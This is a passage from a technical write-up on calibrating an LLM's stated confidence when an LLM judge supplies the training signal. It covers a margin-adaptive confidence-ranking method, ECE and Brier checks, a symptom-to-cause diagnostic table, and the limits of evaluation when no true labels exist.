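Another approach trains a small network to predict when the judge will agree with people. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) show the judge the same comparison many times, each time with a different set of example preferences in the prompt. The network turns the resulting probabilities into one confidence score. They train it on about 3,000 additional examples per dataset, using a ranking loss that pushes it to score verdicts that match people's higher than those that don't, by a margin that adapts during training.

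With five simulated annotators and five examples each, their formula allows up to 155 prompts for each comparison, so the method can take a lot of compute. But it improved discrimination. For Llama 3 70B on HH-RLHF, a set of helpful and harmless responses, AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the judge's own token probability.

A ranking loss doesn't set the scale of the confidence score, so Jin and colleagues use another 500 labelled comparisons to choose a cut-off. They start from the most confident verdicts and lower the cut-off as long as a statistical upper bound on the disagreement rate stays below 15%. The system sends comparisons below the cut-off to a larger judge and leaves them undecided if no judge is confident enough.

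In theory, at least 90% of runs should reach 85% agreement with people. With the better of two sequences of judges, 94.8% of runs did so on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but only 79.2% on TL;DR summaries and 51.6% on HH-RLHF. The method still beat every alternative in the test. The guarantee assumes that higher confidence always goes with less disagreement, which isn't always true of real scores.

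Even where the target holds, the system kept only 38% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 56% on Chatbot Arena. The ones it kept are probably easier than average, so a developer can use them to rank answers but not to estimate the student's success rate.

### Checks on the trained student

The most important check is to score the student against true labels that the judge had no part in. Suppose there are three equal groups of answers with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the student has learned its confidence perfectly from the lenient judge. It states confidences of 88.5%, 62.5% and 36.5% for the three groups. Its ECE is 0.135 against the true labels, even though it is zero against the judge's marks.

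A small test set inflates ECE, because chance alone moves accuracy within each bin. With 300 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated student would still have an ECE of about 0.06, and with 3,000 answers about 0.02. An improvement from 0.08 to 0.05 on 300 answers is therefore weak evidence of better calibration. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins.

Reports should always give calibration alongside discrimination, accuracy and the share of questions the student declined. Higher accuracy alone narrows the overconfidence gap, so a developer can also ask the student for its confidence in a fixed set of answers before and after training. If the student has started declining questions, the scores from before and after training should cover the same questions.

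Studies count ties differently. Jin and colleagues' ranking loss, with no margin, counts two equal scores as correctly ordered, so a student that states 90% for everything would get a perfect score. The same student would score 0.5 on the usual AUROC and zero on a measure that gives ties no credit, like the one in the CaOPD experiments. Reporting the share of tied pairs removes the ambiguity.

A histogram of the student's stated confidence values shows how they are spread, which an average hides. It is useful to compare the number of different values the student uses, and the share of answers at the most common value, before and after training. Sampling the student's confidence in one fixed answer several times also shows how much it varies by chance.

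Finally, the student needs to be tested on tasks it has not trained on, because good calibration may not carry over, as the RLCR results showed. Changing difficulty and subject separately makes the cause of any miscalibration easier to find. A student that always states 65% confidence, because that was its average success rate in training, will look calibrated on a new subject of similar difficulty, but it will be overconfident by 35 points on harder questions that it gets right 30% of the time.

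### From symptom to likely cause

Different faults can produce the same symptom, so each diagnosis in the table comes with a test that would help confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Values piled at 0 and 1 | Rankings based on single outcomes, sharpened by a small β | See whether the switch from low to high confidence falls near 50% accuracy |
| Near-certainty on every answer, AUROC about 0.5 | A judge that rewards confident wording or accepts many wrong answers | Give the judge wrong answers that differ only in stated confidence |
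| Uniform downward shift, AUROC unchanged | A judge that rewards hedging, or pairs that mostly favour the lower number | Count how often the lower number wins in the training pairs |
| Good ECE under the judge's labels, poor ECE under true ones | A judge that accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones | Measure h and f again on the trained student |
| Higher confidence on topics where the student is less accurate | Misconceptions that the judge and student share | Measure h and f for each topic |
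| Confidence close to the judge's accuracy and well above the student's | A judge that ranks by its own certainty | Compare confidence with the student's success rate over repeated answers |
| Good calibration on training tasks only | A student that has learned an average rate | Test on harder questions from the same subject |

A uniform shift in stated confidence is the easiest fault to repair, because a simple curve fitted to a few hundred labelled answers can undo it. Such a curve can't help a student that states the same number for every answer, because it would convert them all to the same new number.

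### Where nobody knows the right answer

Without true labels, we can infer very little about the student's success rate from the judge's acceptance rate. Suppose the judge accepts 62.5% of the student's proposals for new experiments. If the judge is perfect, 62.5% of the proposals are good. If it has the lenient judge's error rates, 50% are good. If it accepts every good proposal and half the bad ones, only 25% are good. All three cases produce the same acceptance rate, so collecting more of the judge's marks cannot distinguish them.

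Asking more judges doesn't solve this either, because they may agree only because they share a misconception. Li limits his method to cases where the calibration questions have known answers. Human votes can calibrate a judge's prediction of what people will prefer, but a judge calibrated to those votes can't tell whether a proposal would work if the voters can't.

Some checks need no labels. A student's confidence in a claim and in its negation should add up to 100%, and a judge's verdict shouldn't depend on the order of the answers. These checks can reveal faults, but passing them proves little, because a student that states 50% for every yes-or-no claim passes the first one.

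A developer can also calibrate the student on similar questions with known answers and assume that the result carries over. For forecasts and proposed experiments, the developer may be able to test that assumption later, when the outcomes are known. Until then, a percentage from the student is an extrapolation from easier-to-check questions, and the results on unseen tasks suggest that it could be far off.
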